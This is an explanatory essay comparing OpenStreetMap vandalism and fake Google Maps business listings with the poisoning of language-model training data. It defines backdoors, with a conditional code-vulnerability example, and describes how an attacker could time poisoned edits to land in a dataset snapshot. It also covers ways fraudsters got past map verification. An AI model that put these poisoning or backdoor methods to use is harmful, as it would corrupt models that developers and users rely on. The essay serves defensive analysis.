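# What map vandalism and fake business listings teach about the poisoning of crowdsourced AI training data

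## Why compare a public map with an AI training dataset?

A crowdsourced map is one that members of the public help to make. OpenStreetMap, the best-known open example, is a free map of the world that volunteers have built since 2004 and that anyone may copy. Google Maps is a commercial product, but it also relies on strangers, mostly business owners and customers, for much of its information about shops, hotels and tradespeople. People have abused both maps. Map vandalism is a deliberately false or damaging edit to a shared map, such as drawing graffiti across OpenStreetMap or deleting thousands of objects in one sitting. Other people create abusive listings by inventing a locksmith on a street that has none, or by taking over a real restaurant's entry without the owner's consent, and make money from the customers they divert.

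The developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also build on material from strangers. They train a model first on pretraining data, a very large body of mostly web text, and then on human-feedback data, which consists of people's ratings of its answers or their choices between two answers. Data poisoning means putting false or crafted material into either kind of data to change how the model behaves. Someone might publish many web pages recommending the same worthless migraine pill. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen phrase or pattern is present. For example, a model might write sound code unless a prompt mentions a particular company, in which case it leaves a security hole.

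Map operators have fought real attackers for years, while research on data poisoning has had far less evidence from outside the laboratory. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), is the main study of how an outsider could poison a web-scale dataset, and it reported that no real attack of this kind was yet known. The Google researcher Kurt Thomas co-wrote both this study and, earlier, the main study of fake map listings, *Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps*, by Huang, Grundman and colleagues (2017).

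### How contributions get in

An OpenStreetMap contributor opens an account, draws or alters features in an editing program, and uploads the edits as a group called a changeset. One changeset can hold up to 10,000 elements, according to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Changeset*. In *how to make saved changes live*, stokesd3 (2011) asked on the project's help forum whether edits had to wait for an administrator, and was told that there was no approval process and changes went live at once. HenryBirks02 (2021) got much the same answer, with the warning that maps drawn from the database refresh at different speeds. The standard layer on the project's own site takes anything from moments to about a month to refresh, depending on the zoom level.

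OpenStreetMap has since limited how fast new accounts can edit. *What happens when VGI is threatened?* (2025), a paper on volunteered geographic information (VGI) by European Commission researchers, describes how the limit followed vandalism that the Israeli OpenStreetMap community reported on October 20, 2023. *Analyzing the Changesets of OSM Newcomers*, from the Heidelberg geoinformation institute HeiGIT, gives the limit as 1,000 edits an hour on an account's first day, rising to 100,000 an hour over the first week. After edits are published, volunteers look through recent changesets in the areas they know, question doubtful ones in public comments and revert bad ones, restoring the earlier version. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Vandalism* page advises them to assume good faith at first, but to revert immediately where they can prove malice in a significant number of edits. The Data Working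 Group handles serious cases and can block accounts.

Google checks a business listing before adding it to the map. In the procedure that Huang and colleagues describe, from 2014 and 2015, an owner signed in with a Google account, entered a name, street address, phone number and business category, and waited for a postcard with a PIN. Typing the PIN into a web form showed that the owner could collect mail at the address. An automatic or human reviewer then looked at the listing. The postcard is an example of verification, a check that a contributor controls the address, phone number or premises claimed. Google's current instructions list phone calls, text messages, email, live or recorded video and, for some businesses, the postcard. Google picks the methods, and its review can take up to five business days.

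Ordinary users can also suggest changes to somebody else's listing. In *New ways we’re protecting businesses on Maps*, Google product manager Samantaray (2026) reports 80 million suggested updates in 2025, and 79 million inaccurate or unverified edits that Google blocked. Samantaray does not say whether the 80 million includes the blocked edits.

Web text reaches a model without its author submitting anything. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, automatically copies public web pages and publishes the copies. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from two weeks of that month. Developers download such archives and filter them heavily. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data along with its models, describes this process in unusual detail in *Olmo 3* (2025). Its team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common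 Crawl archives. Filters removed sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, then pages that were too short, too long, full of symbols or repetition, or not in English, which left about 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each document for quality, and the team repeated high-scoring text and dropped low-scoring text. Apart from the blocklist, these tests use only the text itself, and none of them checks who wrote a page or whether its content is true.

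Human judgements take a longer road. In the standard procedure, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, a pretrained model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and training fits the scores to the choices by the rule

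$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one; if one leads by two points, the chance that a person prefers it is about 88%. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers use preference data as a proxy because nobody can write down exactly what people want from an answer.

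The preferences often come from annotators whom the developer recruits, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists other language models as a second source. The public can also supply them. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* discloses that an April 2025 ChatGPT update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users as an additional reward signal.

### The four steps of an attack

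On any of these routes an attack has to complete four steps, and a defender can stop it at any one of them.

1. The system accepts the contribution. On OpenStreetMap this takes an account, and on Google Maps usually a mailbox, a phone or a convincing video. A poisoned web page has to lie where the crawler goes and then get past the filters. Poisoned feedback takes a job as an annotator or, where a developer learns from clicks, a user account. If acceptance depends on votes or reputation, an attacker can use Sybil accounts: many accounts or devices that one party runs and passes off as independent people. One person with twenty logins, all approving the same false street name, would be an example. Huang and colleagues mention them as something an abuser of Google Map Maker would have needed. Map Maker was an editing tool, since closed, in which users voted on each other's changes.

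2. The contribution survives until someone copies or uses it. The time between a false contribution going live and its removal is the detection lag; for the fake listings in the 2017 study the median was 8.6 days. A live map misleads people throughout the lag. Dataset builders usually work from a snapshot, a dated copy that stays as it was when somebody corrects the original, so for them one moment decides. OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Planet.osm* describes a weekly snapshot of the entire map, which the project normally begins to make at about 01:10 UK time on Monday. A false edit from 01:00 that a volunteer reverted at 01:30 would still be in that week's file. Carlini and colleagues state the condition exactly: if $t$ is the time of the snapshot and $\Delta$ the detection lag, the poison gets in whenever the attacker makes the edit between $t-\Delta$ and $t$. Wikipedia's volunteers revert vandalism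 within minutes on average, which makes the window narrow, but an attacker who knows $t$ can aim for it.

3. It changes what users get. A map shows an entry more or less as it came in, though ranking still matters. Fake locksmiths made up 42.7% of locksmith listings in the United States on an average day of the 2017 study and drew only 11.1% of the views. A chatbot's user never sees the poisoned web page at all. The page is one document among billions, and the attack fails if training on it leaves the model's answers as they were. Poisoned feedback has further to travel, because it must bend the reward model enough to bend the main model in turn.

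4. It outlasts correction. How long is long enough depends on the aim: a fake locksmith can earn money in a week, while a backdoor is worthless unless it is still there when the developer releases the model. A revert on OpenStreetMap repairs the database at once, and anyone who applies the project's minutely, hourly or daily change files gets the repair soon afterwards. Common Crawl's archives have no equivalent. Its executive director, Skrenta (2025), in *Setting the Record Straight*, explains that staff cannot edit a published archive without breaking its integrity, so they carry out removals in later crawls and in the public index. For *Olmo 3*, a model of late 2025, the team used a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, with whatever errors Wikipedia held that month. The team's treatment of near-copies on the web cuts both ways. It kept the version that the crawler had fetched last, so a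 lightly corrected page would displace its vandalised predecessor, and a freshly vandalised page would displace a clean one. Once training is over, deleting a document from the dataset does nothing to the model.

### How to score a defence

A defence can miss bad contributions, and it can produce false positives by treating honest contributions or contributors as malicious. For example, OpenStreetMap's edit limit produces a false positive when it locks out a first-time volunteer halfway through a charity mapping session. Precision and recall measure these errors. Precision is the share of flagged items that are bad, and recall is the share of bad items that the defence flags.

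HeiGIT applied the limit of 1,000 edits an hour to the period from January 1 to October 22, 2023, before the limit existed, and found 3,304 new users who would have hit it. The Data Working Group had blocked 294 of those users for vandalism, out of 895 accounts that it blocked in the period altogether. By a rough calculation, the limit's precision as a detector of vandals is 294/3,304, or about 9%, and its recall is 294/895, or about 33%. These figures are a little unfair, since the limit was meant to contain mass damage and the 895 include people who were not newcomers. The limit looks much better when measured by changesets, because just 134 accounts that no longer exist, some of which administrators had deleted for destructive editing, made 39,978 of the 58,193 changesets that would have hit it.

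Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all contributions that are malicious before any screening. In the 2017 study, fewer than 0.4% of Google's American listings were abusive on an average day, compared with the 42.7% among locksmiths. (Those listings had already passed Google's first checks, so the rate among applications must have been higher.) Suppose Google ran one more check on the live listings that caught 90% of the abusive ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest ones. Among 100,000 listings of all kinds, 400 of them abusive, it would flag 360 fakes and 4,980 honest businesses, a precision of under 7%. Among 100,000 locksmiths, the same check would flag 38,430 fakes and 2,865 honest businesses, a precision of 93%. Poisoned pages are probably much rarer in a web crawl than fake listings are on Google Maps, in which case most of the text that even a good filter removed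 would be honest.

### An argument from analogy

The case for learning from maps is an argument from analogy. The same defences will not necessarily stop attacks on maps and attacks on datasets just because the same four steps describe both, and a shared author is no evidence that they will. Each defence works on maps because of some condition, so we need to identify that condition and check whether it also holds for training data.

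Postcard verification works, to the extent that it does, because a fake shop needs an address that receives mail, and each additional mailbox costs the attacker money. A web page has no street address to test. Volunteers can settle an argument about OpenStreetMap by visiting the street, but there is no equivalent check when an annotator prefers one poem to another. Some of the differences favour the AI developer. A map that held back every edit for three months would be useless for roadworks, whereas the newest web text in *Olmo 3* was already most of a year old when the model came out. A developer could therefore adopt a holding period, a deliberate delay between collecting a contribution and using it, far more easily than a mapmaker could, but someone would have to look for corrections during the delay.

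## Who has vandalised open maps, and how did false edits reach the public?

Around January 12, 2012, two OpenStreetMap accounts began damaging the map in London, New York and elsewhere. They reversed or deleted one-way streets and added an Olympic stadium that did not exist. In *Google IP Vandalizing OpenStreetMap*, Maron, Slater and Coast (2012) traced both accounts to a Google internet address in India. Mocality, a Kenyan business directory, had just complained about the same address after catching Google staff copying its listings and giving false information in phone calls. OpenStreetMap blocked one of the accounts for a day that Friday, but its owner was vandalising the map again on Monday.

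Google replied that two contractors had made the edits on their own behalf and no longer worked on its projects (Gruber, 2012). People within OpenStreetMap disagreed about whether the board should have gone public. Tom Hughes, the administrator who first found the edits, called the accusation "grossly irresponsible" in comments quoted in The Register's *Google accused of vandalising OpenStreetMap* (2012). He thought the project saw this sort of bogus editing all the time, and pointed out that the two accounts might belong to one person. Maron and colleagues answered that no new user makes such edits by accident for hours on end over several days. The edits do look deliberate, since they continued after a block, but nothing in the post or in Google's reply ties them to Google's business.

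In April 2015 a contributor to Map Maker, Google's tool for public edits to its map, drew the robot mascot of Google's Android phone software urinating on the Apple logo, near Rawalpindi in Pakistan. Reviewers checked newcomers' first edits by hand, but the system automatically approved edits from contributors with enough of a record. The vandal had that privilege, according to TheJournal.ie's *A peeing droid has caused Google to suspend its map editing service* (2015). Google called the vandal "a strong user in our community" in an announcement quoted by Search Engine Watch. Cult of Mac describes a second drawing with a complaint about Google's review policy.

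Google quickly removed the urinating Android robot, suspended automatic approval and volunteer moderation worldwide, and began to check every edit by hand. The backlog soon became unmanageable, according to The Next Web's *The peeing Android has forced Google to freeze its map editing tool*. Griffin (2015) reported in *Google Map Maker suspended after it was used to draw Android urinating* that Google had disabled all editing by May 12. Google closed Map Maker permanently in 2017.

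Players of Pokémon GO, a phone game that sends people outdoors to catch creatures, had a more practical reason to falsify a map. The game's developer, Niantic, took map data from OpenStreetMap, and players worked out that this data affected which creatures appeared. Some of them drew parks and water that did not exist. In *Cartographic Vandalism in the Era of Location-Based Games* (2020), Juhász and co-authors found that individual players did this briefly and sporadically, while a dedicated group of volunteers kept repairing the map. The volunteers caught most of the harmful edits quickly and got faster over time. A false edit could help a player only if Niantic copied the map before the edit was removed.

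### New York, August 2018

Mapbox combines map data from more than 130 sources, including OpenStreetMap, and supplies the result to other companies' apps. On the morning of August 30, 2018, people who opened Snapchat, the Weather Channel or the bicycle-hire app Citi Bike saw New York City labelled with an antisemitic name. OpenStreetMap's volunteers had removed that name from their database almost three weeks earlier.

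OpenStreetMap's statement that day, *OSM condemns recent anti-semitic vandalism* (2018), confirmed that the name had come from its database. Volunteers had found and fixed it within two hours and blocked the vandal. The statement's date for the edit, "a month ago", is imprecise. TechSpot (2018) reported that Nelson de Oliveira of the Data Working Group said the vandalism was 20 days old, which means it happened on August 10, the date given in The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018).

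*Zero tolerance for hate speech*, by Mapbox's chief executive, Gundersen, gives the company's account. Mapbox's software screened incoming changes, checking labels with models trained on profanity and contentious terms, and at least one person had to approve each review. According to *Hack causes major apps to show anti-Semitic name* (Villarreal, 2018), the vandal attempted more than 80 changes, and Mapbox stopped all of them except the new name for New York. The software flagged that edit on August 16, according to The Map Room. A human reviewer then approved it by mistake, and it went live at 08:30 UTC on August 30. It stayed up for four hours, or longer on phones that had stored the map. Bloomberg's *‘Digital Graffiti’ on Mapbox Highlights the Pitfalls of Open Data* (2018) says the name was visible for roughly an hour, across dozens of apps. Bloomberg may have confused the total time with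 the 57 minutes Mapbox took to fix the label after a customer reported it.

Gundersen says the software worked and a person failed, but the details suggest that the software was partly at fault. It marked the change as significant because New York is a major feature, but it did not treat the word "Jew" in the new name as a further risk, since many legitimate labels contain it. The reviewer was therefore warned that the change was important, but apparently not that it was hateful. Vandalism was also rare. Mapbox was reviewing about 70,000 changes a day and blocking around 50 incidents of vandalism from OpenStreetMap, or roughly one for every 1,400 changes. At that rate a reviewer will eventually approve a bad change, and Gundersen concedes that the design allowed a single person's mistake to reach the map.

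A simpler check, comparing the suspicious label with the current OpenStreetMap database, would have caught the false name. By August 16 the name had been gone from OpenStreetMap for six days, so anyone who made the comparison would have known to reject it without having to judge which words are offensive.

Like Mapbox, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, serves maps made from OpenStreetMap data and copied the vandalism. On August 11 a user reported that its maps still showed the false name after OpenStreetMap had fixed it. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *is showing old vandalized version of OSM* (2018), an engineer gave a probable explanation. An update at about 01:30 on August 11 had brought in the bad data, and the next night's update had brought in the correction, but Wikimedia's servers were keeping finished map images for 24 hours. The engineer cleared them by hand on the afternoon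 of August 12. If OpenStreetMap did repair the name within two hours, the nightly update must have run during that time. Another participant expected many more such cases once people realised "what an effective vandalism vector this is".

Wikimedia copied the map every night, so it took in the false name almost at once and removed it within about two days. Mapbox had a review and a long delay before publishing, and the false name remained in its copy until almost three weeks after the correction. The delay did not help, apparently because nobody checked the source again before publishing.

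### Scripted attacks, 2023 and 2024

In the third quarter of 2023, vandals removed or replaced Russian place names across OpenStreetMap, mostly using scripts and accounts that were apparently created automatically. They usually deleted the accounts afterwards to make the edits harder to revert. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *DWG Activity Report Q3 2023* adds that some account names resembled those of real contributors, and that the Data Working Group also had to deal with unfounded complaints about people helping with the repairs. While the vandalism was still going on, one mapper reported more than 4,600 blocked accounts.

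The attack on the map of Israel, which led to the edit limit, followed in October. The volunteer in charge of the repairs listed at least 17 accounts, one named "palestine forever", and started with 66,000 points and 3,000 lines that needed attention. Other people had already tried to help with online revert tools, but some of their repairs were wrong and the volunteer had to fix those too.

Two attacks in spring 2024 were much smaller and more conspicuous. On April 10, three accounts made 1,737 changes. They replaced the points that define existing roads with random points from around the world, which drew long white lines across the map, and they added obscene names, some of which abused a volunteer by name. According to the forum thread *The "OSM Standard tile layer" looks wrong (white lines, abusive comments etc.)* (2024), the attack began at 02:00 UTC, and another mapper started to revert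 it an hour later and took 25 minutes. On May 16, three accounts each made a harmless edit in Eastern Europe, waited at least about twenty minutes, and then vandalised the map worldwide from 22:34 to 22:37. A moderator who took part in the same thread had blocked all three by 22:37, began the revert at 22:49 and finished it in 12 seconds.

People kept seeing the abuse after the edits were reverted. The servers that draw OpenStreetMap's standard map had to process the vandals' edits before they reached the reverts, and some took six hours to catch up. In the meantime they served defaced images, which other machines stored for outside websites for up to seven days. Some users were reportedly still seeing the vandalism about a week after the April attack. The longest-lived copy that volunteers mentioned was a map that still showed the Israel vandalism in mid-2024, because its operator had built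 it from a weekly snapshot containing the false edits and had never updated it.

Administrators responded mostly by restricting accounts and speeding up repairs. In an announcement that The Map Room reproduced, their operations team listed better monitoring, automatic blocking and limits on new accounts, and said that the standard map now recovered faster from large-scale vandalism. Hughes (2024), the administrator who had objected to the fuss in 2012, largely rejected the call for further measures in *Ideas for combating vandalism*. Hughes proposed changing the software that prepares the data for drawing, so that such an attack would cause less disruption.

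Other contributors wanted to protect the people who copy the data. One participant in the forum debate *Cyber attacks in the OSM space* reported that the OpenStreetMap Foundation was seeking money to build a second database, containing only objects and properties that had stayed stable for a day, a week or a month. The plan also included a tool for removing all of a user's edits in one step, and the participant expected the work to take two to three years. The second database would impose a holding period and include the check that Mapbox lacked, because an edit that volunteers reverted during the wait would never qualify. It would do little against an edit that nobody noticed, such as a reversed one-way street on a quiet road, which could stay unchanged for a month and then qualify.

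### The South Korean deletions

A different kind of campaign began in South Korea in late 2025. According to a participant in the discussion *Removing names from Military landuse areas*, a local news report of October 10 presented OpenStreetMap as a security threat, and people began opening accounts to delete military bases. Others removed power plants and transmission stations. On December 3, KennyDap (2025), a mapper from Russia who lives in Seoul, reported in *KennyDap's Diary* rolling back hundreds of changes within a week and, with the moderators' help, banning more than 50 accounts.

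Graeme Fitzpatrick of the Data Working Group told one blocked user that OpenStreetMap's principle is "if it exists, it can be mapped". The project is based in the United Kingdom and does not consider itself bound by South Korean law, so it would treat further deletions as vandalism. His colleague Frederik Ramm acknowledged that two other users might be worried about the data, but reverted their deletions. The mapper who started the discussion *How is your community responding to the removal of security facilities* wrote that, as a Korean national, they found it difficult to work against the deletions, and thanked KennyDap and the moderators for doing so.

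In the same discussion KennyDap argued that the vandals would soon give up, because each act of vandalism took them hundreds of times more effort than the repair. Contributors to the 2024 debate had complained instead that an attacker could waste a lot of other people's time with very little of their own. The accounts probably differ because the vandals used different methods. A mapper can restore a base that somebody deleted by hand with a single click, but cannot do the same for 66,000 points that vandals have moved by script and well-meaning volunteers have moved again.

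Copied map data also caused a problem for the South Korean government. South Korean law restricts the publication of maps of security facilities, and the country's own map services mask them. But in May 2026, The Asia Business Daily's *Korea's security facilities exposed on China's top map platform* reported that Chinese map apps that draw on OpenStreetMap show them. Korean authorities had sometimes got the Chinese maps changed through Korean firms that work with the Chinese companies, but the sites later reappeared, probably because a fresh copy of the source overwrote the changes. Anyone who alters only the copy, whether to hide a base or to remove a slur, may have to do it again after the next update.

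### Motives

In *Defacing the map*, Ballatore (2014) sorted reported incidents on OpenStreetMap and WikiMapia, another collaborative map, into play, ideological, fantasy, artistic and industrial vandalism, plus spam. The list predates Pokémon GO and omits grievance, a motive that became hard to ignore in 2024. One participant in the debate about cyberattacks blamed the recent trouble on "crazy nationalism or individuals sulking because we kicked them out". The table groups the cases by the vandal's motive, because that largely determines how long a false edit has to last to serve its purpose.

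| Motive | Example | What the vandal needs |
|---|---|---|
| Play or fantasy | "West Harrisburg", a town that somebody invented in 2010, with streets across farms and forests | A place on the map, and perhaps an audience |
| Politics | The renaming of New York; the deletion of Korean bases | Viewers for a slogan, however briefly; a lasting gap for a deletion |
| Commercial interest | A French bank's attempt to hide its data centre | An edit that survives for as long as the business has something to hide |
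| Game advantage | False parks and water for Pokémon GO | An edit that survives until the game's developer copies the map |
| Grievance | Abuse of a named volunteer in 2024 | Work and distress for the people who run the project |

According to a mapper in the discussion that the Korean contributor started, the French bank's attempt backfired: it drew attention to the data centre, and volunteers mapped it in more detail than before.

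Several cases would fit more than one row. The 2012 edits would count as industrial vandalism if someone at Google had ordered them, and as play or spite if two contractors were amusing themselves. The reversed streets would look the same in either case. OpenStreetMap records the account, the time and the change, but it records a reason only if the contributor gives one, and that reason may be false.

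### What counts as vandalism

In at least one of the Korean deletions, the person who removed data may have been partly right. In March 2026 Ramm, in *recoverpoint blocked by woodpeck*, blocked a local contributor for four days for deleting a military base that a foreigner had mapped, explaining, "If you do that, then you are the vandal." In comments on OpenStreetMap, the contributor said that the paths inside the base were vehicle roads behind barbed wire and sentries, that some were mapped in the wrong place, and that they were misleading hikers. If that was right, some of the deleted data needed correcting, though not by removing the base.

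Suspicious behaviour does not prove intent to vandalise. The vandals of 2023 deleted their accounts after using them, but so did a contributor to *Odd edits in Italy* who had been arguing about how to label the boroughs of New York. The contributor says other people then reverted the edits and called them vandalism merely because the account no longer existed. The contributor restored the work from other accounts, which must have looked more suspicious. Experienced mappers also misjudge each other. In *TravelerHiker blocked by woodpeck*, woodpeck had to tell two mappers with years of good contributions that neither was a vandal.

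Researchers define map vandalism differently. Ballatore defines it as intentional defacement. *What happens when VGI is threatened?* also requires intent, but describes vandals as intentionally misrepresenting what is on the ground. By that definition, a sincere patriot who deletes a real military base is a vandal, though "defacement" seems a strange word for that edit. Neis and co-authors were building a detector in *Towards Automatic Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap* (2012), so they had to work from what the database records, such as who created, changed or deleted an object. In *Detecting vandalism in OpenStreetMap*, Neis (2017) still stressed the importance of distinguishing between different types of vandalism.

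A study that counts only damage proven to be deliberate will miss a lot of vandalism, because few vandals explain themselves. Counting all damage, though, will include honest mistakes, such as a beginner deleting a road by pressing the wrong key. Damage is the more useful test for a company that copies the map because, as one participant in the 2024 debate argued, a serious error harms an app's users in the same way whether or not anyone meant it. Moderators, however, have to consider intent when deciding whether to ban someone for years.

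## How do fake businesses get onto commercial maps, and what has reduced them?

Google's *A look at how we tackle fake and fraudulent contributed content*, which covers 2020, distinguishes vandals, who want to make a point or a joke, from fraudsters, who want money. Vandalism is often random, so Google tries to anticipate it, for instance by placing restrictions on edits to the addresses and phone numbers of polling places. A fake listing is profitable if it earns more before Google removes it than it cost to get onto the map, so Google can fight fraud by making fake listings more expensive to get onto the map or by removing them sooner.

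Most of what outsiders know about those costs comes from the 2017 study by Huang and colleagues, four of whom worked at Google. The company gave them a snapshot, dated January 7, 2016, of every owner-registered listing that appeared on Google Maps between June 1, 2014 and September 30, 2015. Google had suspended more than 100,000 of these for abuse (the exact number is confidential), which hid them from searches. The researchers counted a listing as abusive if Google had ever suspended it, and as legitimate if it was active and had never been suspended. The gap between September and January gave Google time to catch the most recent abusive listings and honest owners time to appeal.

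Abusers got tens of thousands of new listings onto the map each month. These were only 15.3% of the abusive listings that people tried to register, because Google suspended the other 84.7% before any user saw them. These figures give a rough idea of an abuser's arithmetic. Each attempt had about a 15% chance of producing a listing, which then lasted a median of 8.6 days, so on average it bought about 1.3 days on the map, and it was worth making if it cost less than 1.3 days' takings. (The median stands in for the mean here, and the mean was probably higher.)

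The abuse was concentrated in a few places and trades. The United States had 56.5% of the abusive listings and India had 17.5%. Locksmiths were by far the worst American trade, with 42.7% of listings abusive, compared with under 0.4% overall. Abusive listings received 0.5% of all impressions (appearances in search results). The risk in locksmith searches also varied widely between nearby places. In New York City, 15.6% of the results were abusive, compared with 83.3% in West Harrison, a suburb to its north.

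### Two ways to earn

Locksmiths, plumbers, electricians and other contractors accounted for 40.3% of the abusive listings worldwide. Customers do not visit a locksmith, so the address on the map has to be nearby but need not be real. The operator scatters listings across a city and gives each one a cheap internet phone number with a local area code. Among American locksmith listings that gave a phone number, 90.6% of the abusive ones and 33.7% of the legitimate ones used internet numbers. Calls go to a call centre, which quotes a low price and passes the job to someone nearby. That person presses the customer to pay much more once the job is done.

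Restaurants and hotels made up only 12.7% of abusive listings worldwide, but in the United States they received 53.5% of all views of abusive listings, compared with 3.5% for contractors. In this second scheme, the abuser takes over a real business's listing, replaces its link with one to their own booking or ordering page, and collects a commission on each order. Customers still get the meal or room they ordered, and Huang and colleagues found no evidence that these listings harmed users, only businesses. Joy Hawkins, who runs an agency that helps businesses appear in local searches, describes in *Is Google really keeping fake listings off Google Maps?* how marketing firms copy a restaurant's entire website and then refuse to return the listing when the owner finds out.

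The gap in views probably reflects how much money each customer brings in. The commission on a pizza is small, so referral fraud needs a busy listing, while a fake locksmith can profit from a few calls.

### What the postcard proved

About half of the abusive listings had passed Google's postcard check, and roughly another 13% had used an automated phone call. Huang and colleagues left out the remaining 36.6%, which had used methods that were out of date or available only on special request, so their account of what went wrong covers only about 63% of the abusive listings.

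The simplest way to get around the postcard check was to rent a mailbox. UPS rents mailboxes in its American stores, and 13.0% of the abusive US listings that passed the check used a UPS store's address. The renters probably had their mail forwarded to one place, so they would not have needed anyone in the towns where they claimed to work. An applicant could also use one address for many listings by making up suite numbers, and Google could not simply ban shared addresses because honest businesses share them too. Some abusers advertised for home workers to receive the postcards, though the evidence for this is a few online posts.

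Other abusers changed the listing after approval. Google sometimes let owners correct or change an address without a new postcard, to save trouble for shops that had moved. An abuser could pass the check at an address they controlled and then move the listing to where the customers were. In the United States, 67.0% of abusive listings changed ZIP code after registration, compared with 9.0% of active ones, and most of the legitimate moves the researchers sampled were to a neighbouring ZIP code. The operator of one locksmith listing in Yadkinville, North Carolina, had collected the postcard at a UPS shop in White Plains, New York. A tenth of abusive American listings switched to an unrelated line of business after approval, and three-quarters of those became locksmiths. Their operators may have thought that a restaurant would pass review more easily than a locksmith.

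Abusers could claim a restaurant's listing without having a mailbox. Google sent the PIN to the restaurant, and a few days later the abuser phoned and talked an employee into reading it out.

In all these cases the postcard worked as designed, showing that somebody had access to the mail at one address on one day. Google then relied on it for things it could not establish, such as where the listing would appear a month later, or whether the person who entered the PIN was the one who had opened the envelope.

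Postcard verification does seem to have kept the number of fake listings down. Huang and colleagues report that over a similar period spammers registered 600,000 accounts on the Chinese social network Renren and more than a million on Twitter, where signing up required no postcard. They suggest that the expense of mail explains the difference. That is plausible, but the comparison is loose, because a spammer can use a million Twitter accounts, while a group running fake locksmith listings has to answer the calls and could hardly do so for a million listings.

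### The repairs and the 70% fall

Grundman and Thomas (2017), who had both co-written the study, announced Google's repairs in *Keeping fake listings off Google Maps* the day before the study was presented at a conference. The table matches each weakness with the repair that they or Huang and colleagues describe.

| Weakness | How abusers used it | Google's repair |
|---|---|---|
| Many postcards to one address | Rented boxes and invented suite numbers | A limit on postcards per address; no bulk registration at most addresses |
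| Addresses that a mail carrier could read but Google's software could not | A pin on the map far from the real mailbox | Software that detects deliberately mangled text and ignores it |
| Moves after approval | Approval in one town, customers in another | A new check unless the move is short, such as within a ZIP code |
| Changes of business type after approval | Restaurants that turned into locksmiths | Extra checks on such changes |
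| No proof of trade | Unaccredited contractors | A trial of "advanced verification" for locksmiths and plumbers |
| Owners who could be talked out of their PIN | Takeovers of restaurants and hotels | No specific repair announced |

By 2017, according to Grundman and Thomas, the number of abusive listings and the number of times people saw them had both fallen by 70% since abusive listings peaked in June 2015. Measuring from the peak makes the decline look larger, because June 2015 alone produced 13.1% of the abusive listings in a sixteen-month study, about twice an average month's share. If the 70% refers to new listings per month, the 2017 level was about 37% below the study's monthly average.

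That is still a substantial improvement, and the timing supports Google's explanation for it. Registrations of abusive listings climbed steadily until June and fell from July, when Google introduced a new defence. We can't tell from the published figures which change reduced abuse the most, because Google made several within about a year and gave one total for all of them.

### The listings nobody caught

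Grundman and Thomas also wrote that fewer than 0.5% of local searches lead to fake listings. Blumenthal, who writes about local search, objected in *Spam In, Garbage Out* (2017) that the study had counted only the fakes that Google caught. Blumenthal compared this to a policeman who watches a road, misses some of the cars, and then reports the share of drivers he charged as the share who speed.

Huang and colleagues acknowledged that they could not estimate how many abusive listings Google had overlooked, but Google's announcement did not mention this. The paper explains that checking a sample by hand would not help, because a street photograph may be out of date and cannot show whether a listed suite exists. If a locksmith gives only a phone number, the only sure test is to call, hire whoever turns up and find out whether they have a licence.

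The same gap affects Google's claim that it stopped 85% of fake listings before they appeared, as Hawkins pointed out. Let $B$ be the abusive listings that Google stopped before publication, $A$ those it suspended afterwards, and $U$ those it never caught. Google's figure is $B/(A+B)$, whereas the recall of its checks before publication is

$$\frac{B}{A+B+U}.$$

Recall was about 73% if Google missed as many live fakes as it caught, and about 33% if it missed ten times as many. The study's data fit both cases equally well. Anyone who filters training data for an AI model has the same problem, because the filter's log contains only what the filter removed.

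Huang and colleagues calculated the 0.5% from Google's counts of impressions, so one of Blumenthal's objections, that the figure assumes people see every listing equally often, is wrong. They made that assumption only when they used the share of listings, such as the 42.7% for locksmiths, to approximate a user's chance of meeting a fake.

Blumenthal's best evidence comes from San Diego. In November 2016, Google began to require advanced verification from the city's plumbers, and 89% of their listings disappeared from view. He assumed that most of these were fake by Google's rules, but the true share could be much lower, because honest plumbers who ignored the request would have lost their listings too. Even if only a quarter of the missing listings were fake, they would have made up about 22% of the city's plumber listings, compared with the study's figure of 0.7% for American contractors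 other than locksmiths.

Hawkins gives examples of what the algorithm missed. A law firm with two lawyers had more than 20 listings at rented "virtual offices", some of them too far apart to drive between, and Google reviewed the case and left them all up. A marketing company in Toronto had listed its employees' homes as branches. Three listings had wrongly passed the advanced check. Hawkins also suspected that locksmiths topped the study's table partly because Google had been suspending them more readily than other trades. If so, the study partly measured where Google enforced its rules, and lawyers may have seemed honest because nobody had checked them.

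In 2019, The Wall Street Journal instead surveyed online advertising specialists whom Google had identified as good at fighting fraud. They estimated that about 11 million listings were false on any given day, as quoted in The Map Room's *Millions of Business Listings on Google Maps Are Fake* (2019). They thought that most listings for movers, lawyers, towing firms and several other trades were not where the map placed them. The Journal also checked a search for plumbers in New York City and found false addresses in 13 of the top 20 results, according to FOX 5 NY's *Study*.

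Google disputed the scale of the problem. *How we fight fake business profiles on Google Maps* described fakes as a small percentage of all Google's business profiles, and mentioned that the company had added more than 200 million places to the map over the years. Eleven million would be about 5.5% of those places, which fits Google's description but is more than ten times the American share in the 2017 study. Both sides could therefore be right. The survey of experts is weak evidence for any exact number, because the experts were estimating too, and probably from the trades they knew to be bad. The check of New York plumbers is better evidence, though it covers one search. It also shows why an average over all listings is little use to someone who needs a plumber, since the average includes listings that fraudsters rarely fake, such as rural churches.

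### From postcards to video

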